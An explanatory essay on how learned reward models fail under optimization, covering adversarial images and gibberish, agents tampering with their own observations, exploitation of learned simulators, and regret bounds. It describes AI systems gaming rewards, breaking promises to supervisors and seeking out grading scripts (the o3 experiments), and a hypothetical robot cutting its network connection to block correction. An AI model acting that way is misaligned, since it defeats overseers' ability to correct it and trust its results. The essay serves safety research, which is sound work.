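The highest-scoring image can be meaningful if the model is trained adversarially. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging version of it within a small distance, so that the network learns to label those versions correctly too. Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the margin by which the classifier gets each example right. The penalty is the permitted change per pixel times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 71 in the 7,056-pixel model, so training against shifts of 0.07 per pixel subtracts about 5 from the margin. Weights that don't help to distinguish messy rooms from clean ones would add far more to the penalty than to the margin, so training would shrink them.

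In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a photograph classifier in this way and then followed the gradient of its class scores. The resulting images were varied and clearly resembled the target classes. According to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), following the gradient of an ordinary classifier's class scores produces meaningless changes that people can't see.

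Santurkar and colleagues compared images made with their robust classifier to images from BigGAN, a network built to generate pictures. The robust classifier did better on the Inception Score, 259 to 233. This score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. The robust classifier did much worse on a measure of distance from real photographs, 36.0 to 7.4, where lower is better. The researchers think the Inception Score may overstate the quality of their images, because images that raise one classifier's confidence often raise another's as well.

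These results weaken the argument that a search will always end in static, but they don't refute it. The search started from a random image with the same average and correlations between pixels as photographs of the target class, and it could move only a limited distance from there, so it might have missed a static-like image with an even higher score. The researchers also warn that a classifier with a very simple task may rely on the background. When they trained robust classifiers only to separate horses from zebras, the search changed the background instead of the animal. Separating clean rooms from messy ones may be similarly simple, so a robust reward model for the household robot could still give its highest score to a strange image.

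### Single tokens and short strings

For text, an exhaustive search is possible if the answers are short enough. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model has 100,000 to 300,000 of them. Christian and colleagues could therefore score every one-token answer to their question about the greatest thing ever. They print the top and bottom of the ranking for two of the ten reward models. The highest-scoring tokens were sensible answers, variants of "love" for one model and "freedom" for the other, each about six or seven standard deviations above the average token. One model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mainly to fragments of computer code.

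Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens to "What is the best thing ever?" for the model that favored "love". The highest-scoring answer was ungrammatical but still on topic. It praised love and imperfection, ended with "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68, compared with 4.56 for the best single token on a similar question. Searching for the lowest score instead, they found strings of code fragments that scored as low as −16.97.

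### Long gibberish

The most direct comparison of random and searched inputs for a reward model comes from Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models judge ordinary answers. They also tested a sister model built on a different pretrained network, Qwen3-8B. For each of 100 prompts, they compared three kinds of response:

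- an answer written by GPT-5, as a reference;
- eight strings of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly at random;
- eight strings of gibberish from a language model that they had trained by reinforcement learning, with the target's score as its only reward.

They ran two versions of the search, which differ in how the attacking model's output becomes gibberish. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, how often a response beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Scores are comparable only within a row.

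| Reward model | GPT-5 answers | Random tokens | Searched gibberish, version 1 | Searched gibberish, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama | 17.48 | −3.42 (0%) | 33.64 (97.6%) | 43.78 (100%) |
| Built on Qwen | 8.12 | −7.94 (1.0%) | 16.86 (97.9%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

Both reward models scored random strings far below good answers, but scored strings found by search far above good answers. A person would call both kinds of string gibberish. The strings found by search mix several languages with repeated fragments of code, and none of the printed examples answers its prompt.

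The gap is similar in scale to the one in the pixel example. For the Llama-based model, the lowest of the eight random scores averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33. If the scores for a given prompt follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. The strings found by search would then score very roughly 60 to 70 standard deviations above the random ones, and no practical amount of random sampling would have found one.

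At the start of training, before the search had improved anything, the second version's gibberish scored lower than the random strings. It averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and 1.1% of it scored above the reference. The later rise to 43.78 therefore came from the search rather than from converting fluent text into gibberish.

The strings found by search score highly only as a whole, unlike frames in the pixel model, where each part adds to the score separately. Zhang and colleagues cut the first version's strings short and scored the beginnings with the Llama-based model. In the linear pixel model, seven eighths of the best frame would earn about seven eighths of its score. In this test, the first 1,792 of 2,048 tokens scored only about 7, and the last 256 raised the score to more than 30. At every length tested up to 1,792 tokens, the average score was below that of the GPT-5 answers.

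Other researchers had found much smaller gains from search. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, first scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens with Starling 7B-alpha, another reward model for text. The scores formed a single hump that leaned slightly toward high values, and they could not rule out that extreme scores were more common than a bell curve predicts. They then ran a gradient-guided search over strings of 133 tokens. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text from Llama 7B-chat. The gain was modest given that Llama would write that string about once in 10^582 attempts.

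The difference may come from the reward model, the search method or the length of the strings. Length is a plausible explanation because the long gibberish lost most of its score when Zhang and colleagues shortened it, but neither experiment separates the three. Both experiments support the claim that search finds higher-scoring inputs than random sampling, though nobody can yet predict how much higher for a particular reward model.

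The low scores for random text are evidence that typical unfamiliar inputs don't score highly, at least for language. The same may not be true for images of static. Christian and colleagues suggest that one of their models scores code fragments badly because it was trained for helpfulness, so similar models may have learned that garbled answers are bad. The household robot's ratings contain no comparable information about garbled images.

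### Image and video reward models

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a reward model trained on human ratings of images or video scores pure static. This is the test that matters most for the household robot. Existing tests add only a little noise, so the pictures remain recognizable.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) blends Gaussian noise into the frames that several robot reward models score. Its formula would produce pure noise at 100%, but the reported results are for 5% and 10%. At those levels the strongest model, Robo-Dopamine, kept its high accuracy. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) tested a video reward model by darkening simulated scenes and adding random noise to each pixel. Robots trained with the model's scores did as well as before on four of six tasks and somewhat differently on the other two. These results are encouraging for conditions like a dirty lens or a dim room, but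 they don't show how the models would score pure noise, because a score that barely changes at 10% noise could be high or low at 100%.

People who train image generators treat such scores with caution. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) uses a reward model for beauty on slightly noisy images and notes that its scores for them "may not be accurate". *MIRA* (2025) warns that searches that adjust a generator's random starting noise to raise the finished picture's reward can produce high-scoring pictures that don't match the prompt. It compares methods head to head instead of by raw reward. The generator keeps the results looking like pictures, so this is evidence about fairly ordinary inputs found by search.

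The closest test with pure noise used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP learned from captioned images rather than ratings, but like a reward model it returns one number for an image and a task. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) used the titles of ten famous paintings as captions. The correct painting for each title scored between 0.27 and 0.33. A random noise image scored between 0.12 and 0.18, and its average of 0.14 was slightly higher than the 0.12 average for the nine wrong paintings.

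The researchers then started from a random image and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps, looking for one image that would match all ten titles. The resulting image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title, far higher than any of the real paintings. A second search, which used only the scores and an image-generating network, tested more than half a million candidates and reached scores between 0.32 and 0.38.

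They also included an eleventh caption, "Random noise image". The noise scored 0.28 on it, about as high as a painting scored on its own title, while the gradient-searched image scored 0.24. CLIP's training images probably included labeled pictures of noise, so a household robot's reward model built on a similar pretrained network might already have features that identify static. But the ratings of living rooms would not determine whether those features raise or lower the score.

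## How an agent could come to produce such inputs

A falsely high score does no harm until an agent produces the input that receives it. Whether the agent can produce that input depends on what it controls. Something must also lead the agent to produce it, such as an accident during training or a plan.

### What different agents can reach

A language model faces the fewest obstacles, because it writes the text that the reward model scores. It doesn't control the user's prompt, but it can put any token anywhere in its answer, so it can produce any answer up to its length limit. Some of these answers are still very unlikely. For example, Llama could in principle have written Kwa and colleagues' best string, but it almost certainly never would.

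An image generator sets every pixel of the picture that the reward model scores. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, so they could output something close to static by leaving the noise in place.

A robot can change its camera's view only by moving itself or physical objects, and even a screen doesn't give it full control. Suppose the reward model takes frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and the tablet fills the view so that each camera pixel covers a block of 15 by 15 screen pixels. If every screen pixel is random, each camera pixel averages 225 random values. This makes the standard deviation of its brightness 15 times smaller, about 0.02 instead of 0.29, so the frame is almost uniformly grey. For the camera to record static, the tablet has to show random squares about as large as the area one camera pixel covers. The running example assumes that it does.

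Inputs found by search are even harder to present through a camera. In the linear model with 7,056 random weights, the best frame scores about 35. If the robot holds that picture one camera pixel too far to the left, each brightness value is multiplied by the wrong weight, and the score usually falls to within 1 of zero. Shifting typical static does no harm, because the result is still typical static. A search could look for patterns that keep their score when shifted or blurred, but this would rule out many of the highest-scoring frames.

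The robot may be able to get a high score without a screen, by covering its lens. A black frame contains no speckle and no clutter. The carpet rule, 5s − 2, gives it −2, the score of a messy room, but the clutter rule, 3 − 5c, gives it 3, the score of a clean one. Under the clutter rule, a robot that covers its lens at the start earns about 10,800 in an hour, compared with 6,300 for tidying.

Some agents plan by predicting what they would see after each possible action, then passing the predicted frames to the reward model. The reward model may therefore score frames that no camera could produce. If the agent acts on a plan based on such a frame, it will never observe that frame or receive the reward predicted for it.

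### Agents that alter their own observations

Input tampering means changing what reaches the reward function, without changing the function itself or improving the situation the designers care about. The tablet is one example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a much simpler one, in which an agent moves around a small grid and waters tomatoes by walking over them. At each timestep, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered to the agent. One cell holds a bucket that the agent can put over its head, which makes every tomato look watered.

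An agent that stays in the bucket gets the maximum reward at every timestep. If all the tomatoes start out watered, about half are dry after 23 timesteps and 95% after 100, when the episode ends. Leike and colleagues also counted the tomatoes that really were watered, but didn't show the agent this count. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million timesteps each. Both kinds of agent learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes, so they got high rewards even though few tomatoes were really watered.

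The agents were very unlikely to miss the bucket, because the grid has at most 100 cells and they had many chances to explore it. Rainbow's share of random moves fell gradually from 100% to 1% over 900,000 timesteps, so it made about 450,000 random moves in that period. A living room offers far more possibilities than the grid.

Unlike static, the view from inside the bucket in the tomato example is an ordinary image. It looks exactly like a well-watered garden, so even a perfect judge of pictures would give it full marks. The household equivalent is a printed photograph of the clean living room, which the reward model correctly scores at 3. If the robot spends two minutes fetching the photograph and holds it in front of the lens for the other 58, it earns 10,200, still well above the 6,300 for tidying. Correcting the score for static would therefore not be enough to stop the robot from blocking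 its own view. Leike and colleagues likewise warn that agents with learned rewards may still alter their observations, even after sufficient training.

They also cite a 2011 result by Ring and Orseau that any reinforcement learning agent is vulnerable to this problem. The agent has no evidence that anything is wrong, because as far as it can observe, the bucket might have turned on a sprinkler that waters every tomato. Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2017 that agents should also learn about the reward of states other than the one they are in. For example, someone outside the bucket could report that the tomatoes are dry. This would contradict the view from inside, so the agent could discard the corrupted observation.

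### Exploiting a simulated world

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulation of a video game. In the game, monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room, and the score is the number of timesteps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict what happens next, including whether the agent dies. A small controller then learned to play in the simulation this network produced.

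In some games during early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. In others, its movements made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches states far from the simulator's training data, where its predictions are wrong. The controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, which made it easier to learn to manipulate that state.

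A setting called temperature controls how random the simulation is. The researchers trained controllers at several temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. The simulated monsters never shoot at this temperature, whatever the agent does, so any policy would score well and the controller has nothing to learn. The gap is therefore not quite a case of exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a controller can find and use a simulator's mistakes.

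Survival was a sensible reward in this experiment, and only the simulator was wrong. A household robot that plans with both a learned simulator and a learned reward model could exploit mistakes in either. The simulator's mistakes are easier to notice. If the robot spins around because the simulator predicts that this will make the toys vanish, the next camera frame still shows toys and scores −2. The tablet gives no such warning, because the robot does receive the high score it predicted.

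### Finding the input by trial and error

An agent that learns by trial and error becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward than its other attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behavior spreads under GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations. With each batch of attempts, the logarithm of the weight that the policy gives to a behavior changes by

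Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that sets the speed of learning.

If π is zero, the behavior gains nothing, however much reward it would have earned. Suppose the robot picks up toys in 20% of its attempts, with an average advantage of 0.5. In one attempt in a million, it ends up with static in front of its lens, with an advantage of 3. In units of κη, picking up toys gains 0.1 per batch, and holding up static gains an average of 0.000003.

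A more extreme score for static would hardly speed this up. In a group of 16 attempts, one that scores far above the rest has an advantage of just under 4, whether it leads by a thousand points or a billion, because the outlier also raises the standard deviation used to normalize the advantage.

Trial and error works much better when partial progress also raises the reward. Suppose the robot must pick up the tablet, switch it to static, raise it toward the camera and hold it still, and it gets each step right by accident once in 100 attempts. If only the full sequence earned extra reward, the robot would need about 100 million attempts, which would take 190 years at one attempt per minute.

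But under the carpet rule 5s − 2, static that fills a tenth of the view raises the score of a messy room from −2 to −0.9. The reward starts to rise after the second step, when the static comes into view. The robot gets that far by accident about once in 10,000 attempts, or once a week. From then on, more static in view earns more reward, and each of the last two steps takes about another 100 attempts.

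In one version of the gibberish experiment, a few of the language model's strings beat GPT-5's answers from the start, so training had something to reinforce.

### Choosing an input the agent has never tried

A planner doesn't have to wait for an accident. If it can predict what the tablet would look like and how the reward model would score that view, it can pick the tablet the first time. The Alignment Forum post that most resembles the tablet story builds its main argument on this ability. The post makes generous assumptions about everything except the reward model:

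1. The designers have a perfect way to judge outcomes, but each judgment is expensive.
2. They therefore train a reward model on a limited number of judgments and keep updating it as the agent does new things.
3. The agent really does try to maximize the reward model's score and has no other goal.
4. The agent can work out which plans would score highly without trying them first.
5. Among the many unfamiliar outcomes, the reward model scores some above anything the designers would want.
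6. The agent finds a plan that leads to such an outcome and carries it out. Only then can the designers judge the outcome and correct the reward model.

Designers can often fix a reward model's mistake by updating the model. If the household robot spends an hour watching static on the tablet instead of tidying, raters give the static a low rating, and the designers train the next version of the reward model on that rating.

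The update doesn't help if the plan does lasting harm the first time or prevents the update. The agent may have a reason to prevent it. The current reward model scores an hour of static at 32,400 and an hour in a clean room at 10,800, so by the scores the robot is trying to maximize, a correction would lose it 21,600 per hour. If the robot could foresee the correction, it would rate a plan that began with cutting off its network connection higher than one that didn't.

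The post's author thinks the problem is probably serious but wouldn't be shocked if it never arose in practice. More powerful reward models might become robust enough, though they would have to be robust across the whole space of inputs, not only close to the training data. The author also worries that a reward model with such good judgment might need goals and plans of its own, which could make it dangerous. The highest-scoring outcomes might also be imperfect but still very good. Designers could score the agent's actions as well as the results, so that searching for inputs that fool the reward model would score badly. Such a search would be hard to recognize, however, because designers do want the agent to look for actions that score well. The author also suggests several remedies, such as penalizing unfamiliar outcomes.

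The author is much less sure that the problem is fundamental for agents that cannot plan. To run into it by planning, an agent must predict both the outcome of its actions and the score the reward model would give that outcome. Predicting the score is easy for an agent that uses the reward model inside its planner, because it scores every imagined outcome before choosing one. Predicting the outcome is harder. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator couldn't keep track of how many monsters were in the room, and a simulator trained on ordinary living rooms may be unable to predict what a tablet full of static looks like. This difficulty protects against weak planners, but the protection shrinks as simulators improve.

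### Whether trained policies pursue reward at all

The argument also assumes that the agent tries to maximize reward. Alex Turner challenged this assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to adjust a policy's weights, but the finished policy can earn high reward without representing reward or reasoning about it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats one of Turner's examples, in which training might produce a pattern that runs a grabbing routine whenever trash appears near the center of view.

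A household robot with only such habits would tidy the room and leave the tablet alone. The reward model's score of 9 for static wouldn't affect what the robot does, because it never held up static during training and doesn't use the reward model afterwards.

The objection is strong against the idea that every trained agent will look for its reward model's mistakes, but an agent could still come to produce such inputs in two ways. A planner that scores its options with the reward model is built to choose the ones that score highest. And an agent that happens to produce a high-scoring input during training can acquire a habit of producing it, even if it has no concept of reward. The tomato agents learned to use the bucket in this second way.

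In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on the answer. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward without seeking it in this sense, because it had no concept of reward to reason with. A language model could seek reward without hacking it if it considered rigging the tests for its code, expected a grader to notice, and solved the problem properly instead.

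### Evidence from o3

Experiments can investigate whether language models become reward-seeking during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know how much each version's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

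To change those beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each style appeared. Giving users the opposite preference rules out the possibility that a copy adopted the grader's style to please users, on the assumption that they liked it too.

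On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader over users more than earlier versions did. The pattern was similar when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the training run. Training had therefore made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular.

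Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not complete its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

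The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading the first set, so the first set did not make it less honest. After the second set, it nearly always kept its word. In this test, its honesty depended mostly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to regulators.

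To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack its rewards. The gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for this copy, compared with 33 for the original model.

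These results are compatible with Turner's essay, which says only that a trained policy need not seek reward, but they make it hard to assume that large language models won't. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. It may also depend on the model or how its developers trained it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

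Reward-seeking gives a model a reason to exploit its reward model's mistakes, but not the knowledge to do so. In the experiments, o3 learned what the grader favored from documents. A language model would have no comparable source for learning which 2,048 tokens of gibberish score 43, and it could not work this out from what graders usually reward. It would need access to the reward model to try out candidates. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions looked for the grader in up to a third of samples, for example by opening a grading script. A script can be short enough for an agent to read, but the agent would learn little from reading a reward model's billions of weights. If it could run the network, it could use it to search for high-scoring inputs.

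### When training favors reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favor widely applicable patterns of thought because it reinforces them in more circumstances. Reasoning about reward can help in almost any task that has a grader, whereas habits such as grabbing trash are useful in only a few situations.

The formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* can show how this might work. Suppose training consists of 1,000 batches, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has its own useful habit, which appears in 10% of attempts there. Reasoning about reward appears in only 0.5% of attempts, but in every environment. Assume both have an advantage of 1, and ignore changes in their shares during training.

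With 10 environments, each habit gains 0.1 in each of 100 batches, for a total of 10. Reasoning about reward gains 0.005 in each of 1,000 batches, for a total of 5, so the habits grow faster. With 100 environments, each habit has only 10 batches and gains 1, while reasoning about reward still gains 5. The two gains are equal at 20 environments. If reasoning about reward were ten times rarer at the start, the gains would be equal at 200 environments.

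*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy model with the same kind of trade-off. In it, training that is varied enough can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at first. A commenter points out that this happens only if what a model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to the others, which the example above assumes. The commenter adds that even if reasoning about reward is not very useful at first, it may also improve quickly with practice because it helps a model discover effective strategies.

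Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. By this reasoning, a robot that has learned only to tidy one living room would probably rely on habits and ignore the tablet. A general-purpose robot trained on thousands of tasks would be more likely to pursue reward itself and to know how to use a tablet.

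## How a small average error becomes a large loss

Engineers usually test a reward model on rated frames that were not used in training. A low average error on these frames does not limit how much true reward an agent can lose, because the agent may spend most of its time on frames that are rare in the test data.

Suppose static makes up 0.01% of the data and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 10. The best ordinary state of the room has a true reward of 1. If the model scores every other frame correctly, its average error is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. But an agent that maximizes the learned reward goes to static, if it can reach it, and stays there, because static scores 10 and the best ordinary state scores only 1. The agent's regret, which is the true reward it loses by following this policy instead of the best one, is 1 per step, the maximum possible in this example.

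Testing would probably not reveal the problem. A test set of 10,000 frames contains one frame of static on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If the engineers have the model compare random pairs of frames instead, only about 0.02% of the pairs will include static, so getting all of those wrong would lower the accuracy from 100% to 99.98%. The agent would lose just as much if the model scored static 1.01 too high instead of 10, and that error would add only 0.0001 to the average.

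Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that what matters is the true value of whatever the optimizer picks, and that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee that this value is high. In the example, optimization raises the share of time the agent spends looking at static from 0.01% to 100%, so the average error over the frames it sees rises from 0.001 to 10.

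Ordinary curve fitting can produce such an error even with unlimited data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove this with a treatment whose amount ranges from 0 to 1. In one version of their example, the true benefit rises in a straight line to 1 at an amount of 0.99, then drops to 0 at an amount of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The mean squared error is only 0.0033, but the line is highest at an amount of 1, where it predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small without reducing the loss from choosing the amount with the highest predicted benefit. Fitting a second model to fresh data would give the same line, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

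Bastani and colleagues also simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no method could do better than random assignment, yet the standard evaluation method estimated gains of about 60%.

### When a low average error is enough

A low average error limits regret if the data include every state often enough. Suppose each state makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is e. Regret per step is at most the sum of the errors for the truly best state and the state the agent picks. Both errors count toward the average, so their sum is at most e/p. In the example, e/p is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, which is a useless limit because the agent can't lose more than 1. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would take an average error of 0.00001, a hundred times lower.

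In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret in reinforcement learning. But they also prove that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Similar problems persist when training penalizes the policy for changing too much.

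The guarantee doesn't help the household robot, because its raters never saw static and p is therefore 0. The reward model could score every rated frame perfectly and still give static a 9.

How much an error matters depends on how far optimization moves the agent away from the data. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proves an upper bound on regret for language models that write several answers and let a reward model choose one. One term in the bound multiplies the root-mean-square error on the model's original answers by √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how much the distribution of answers has changed. If an agent moves entirely to a state that made up 0.01% of its original distribution, 1 + χ² is 10,000 and the multiplier is 100. In the static example, the root-mean-square error is √(0.0001 × 10²) = 0.1. Multiplying it by 100 gives 10, the amount by which the reward model overrates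 static.

No training method can remove this dependence in every case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learning method, there is some true reward for which the regret is on the order of √(Cε), where ε is the average squared error and C is larger when the data cover the relevant behavior less well. This is a worst-case result, so a particular reward model may do much better.

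### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Small random errors can also mislead an agent that chooses among many options. Suppose a million plans are equally good, and the reward model's score for each has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average about 0 across all the plans. But the highest of ten scores is too high by 1.5 on average, the highest of a hundred by 2.5, and the highest of a million by about 4.9. In auctions this is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

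Selection can favor overestimates even when there is only one candidate, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a change to a system makes it worse by 1, and the measurement of its effect has a standard deviation of 1. If engineers adopt the change only when it measures as an improvement, they will adopt it 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will be 1.53 too high on average.

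If the plans differ in quality, choosing the one with the highest score still helps. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how much of the winning score is error. If the true rewards and the errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best-scoring plan of a million scores about 6.9, and half of that is true reward. The planner overestimates its reward, but the plan is still excellent. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the winning score rises to about 10.9, but only 2.2 of it is true reward. So independent, normally distributed errors reduce the benefit of choosing by score, but they don't make the chosen plan worse than average.

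The household robot's errors are correlated. It overrates all typical frames of static by about the same amount, so choosing among a million of them gains little over taking any one of them. This shared error is harmful because it doesn't extend to views of the room. If the robot overrated every option equally, their ranking wouldn't change.

Errors in language reward models needn't be independent either. Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that picking the highest-scoring of N answers leads to reward hacking when N is large.

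### What a penalty for changing the policy does

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward when training moves a policy away from its original behavior. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and averages it over the actions the new policy takes. The KL divergence is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and ln(10,000), or about 9.2, if the policy now always does something it used to do 0.01% of the time.

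The designers choose a weight β for the penalty. Hsu and colleagues note that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the original policy spends 0.01% of its time at static and divides the rest equally between states worth 1 and states worth 0. The reward model still scores static at 10 and everything else correctly.

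| Penalty weight β | Time at static | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 54% | 5.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 10.00 | 0.0001 |

With a strong penalty, the true reward improves a little, from 0.50 to 0.62. Reducing the penalty weight from 2 to 1 makes the policy worse than before training. The learned reward rises at every step, so it can't be used to detect when the true reward starts to fall.

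### Heavy-tailed errors

Some penalty weights work well in this example, but Kwa and colleagues prove that such a weight may not exist if extremely large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as 1/t³ does, while a bell curve is light-tailed.

If a policy produces an output with error above t in a fraction 10/t of cases and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 or more. The table shows the new policy's KL divergence from the original for two error distributions.

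| Errors above t | Share of outputs | KL divergence if the chance is 1/t³ | KL divergence for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 5,000,000 |

With heavy tails, the policy can get the same gain for almost no penalty by producing rarer and more extreme outputs. In the last row, it behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so its true reward hardly changes. Replacing 10 with a larger number works the same way. Some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high learned reward, an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no more true reward than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Training wouldn't necessarily produce such a policy, since other policies can also score very highly.

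The language-model version of this theorem assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets these assumptions because each token is added to the text and the reward model scores the finished answer. The household robot violates both, since it sometimes drops toys and it receives reward for every frame.

The robot's scores have a maximum, so they aren't heavy-tailed in the strict sense either. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the robot could still choose the tablet. Suppose its original policy tidies almost every time and holds up static on the tablet in one hour out of a million. A policy that always holds up static has a KL divergence of 13.8 from the original. The tablet earns 31,080 in an hour and tidying earns 6,300, so the robot does better with the tablet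 unless β is above about 1,800.

### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero, if the errors and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other and the true reward has no upper limit. The household robot's true reward does have an upper limit, because a room can't be better than perfectly clean. Its errors also aren't independent of the true reward, because the largest error occurs when a tablet hides the room.

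Independence between error and true reward matters even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and all other candidates are scored perfectly. Extremely high scores then nearly always belong to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings the average true reward back to 0. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and quality explains why earlier experiments found quality falling under optimization, even though the reward models in those experiments seem to have light tails.

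*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for some heavy-tailed errors. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's, higher scores among the top scores go with lower true reward, even when the errors are independent of the true reward.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models for text. The smaller model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave random strings scores that roughly followed a bell curve. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat also roughly followed a bell curve. This second test is more relevant because a penalty would normally compare the trained policy with a model like Llama. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret.

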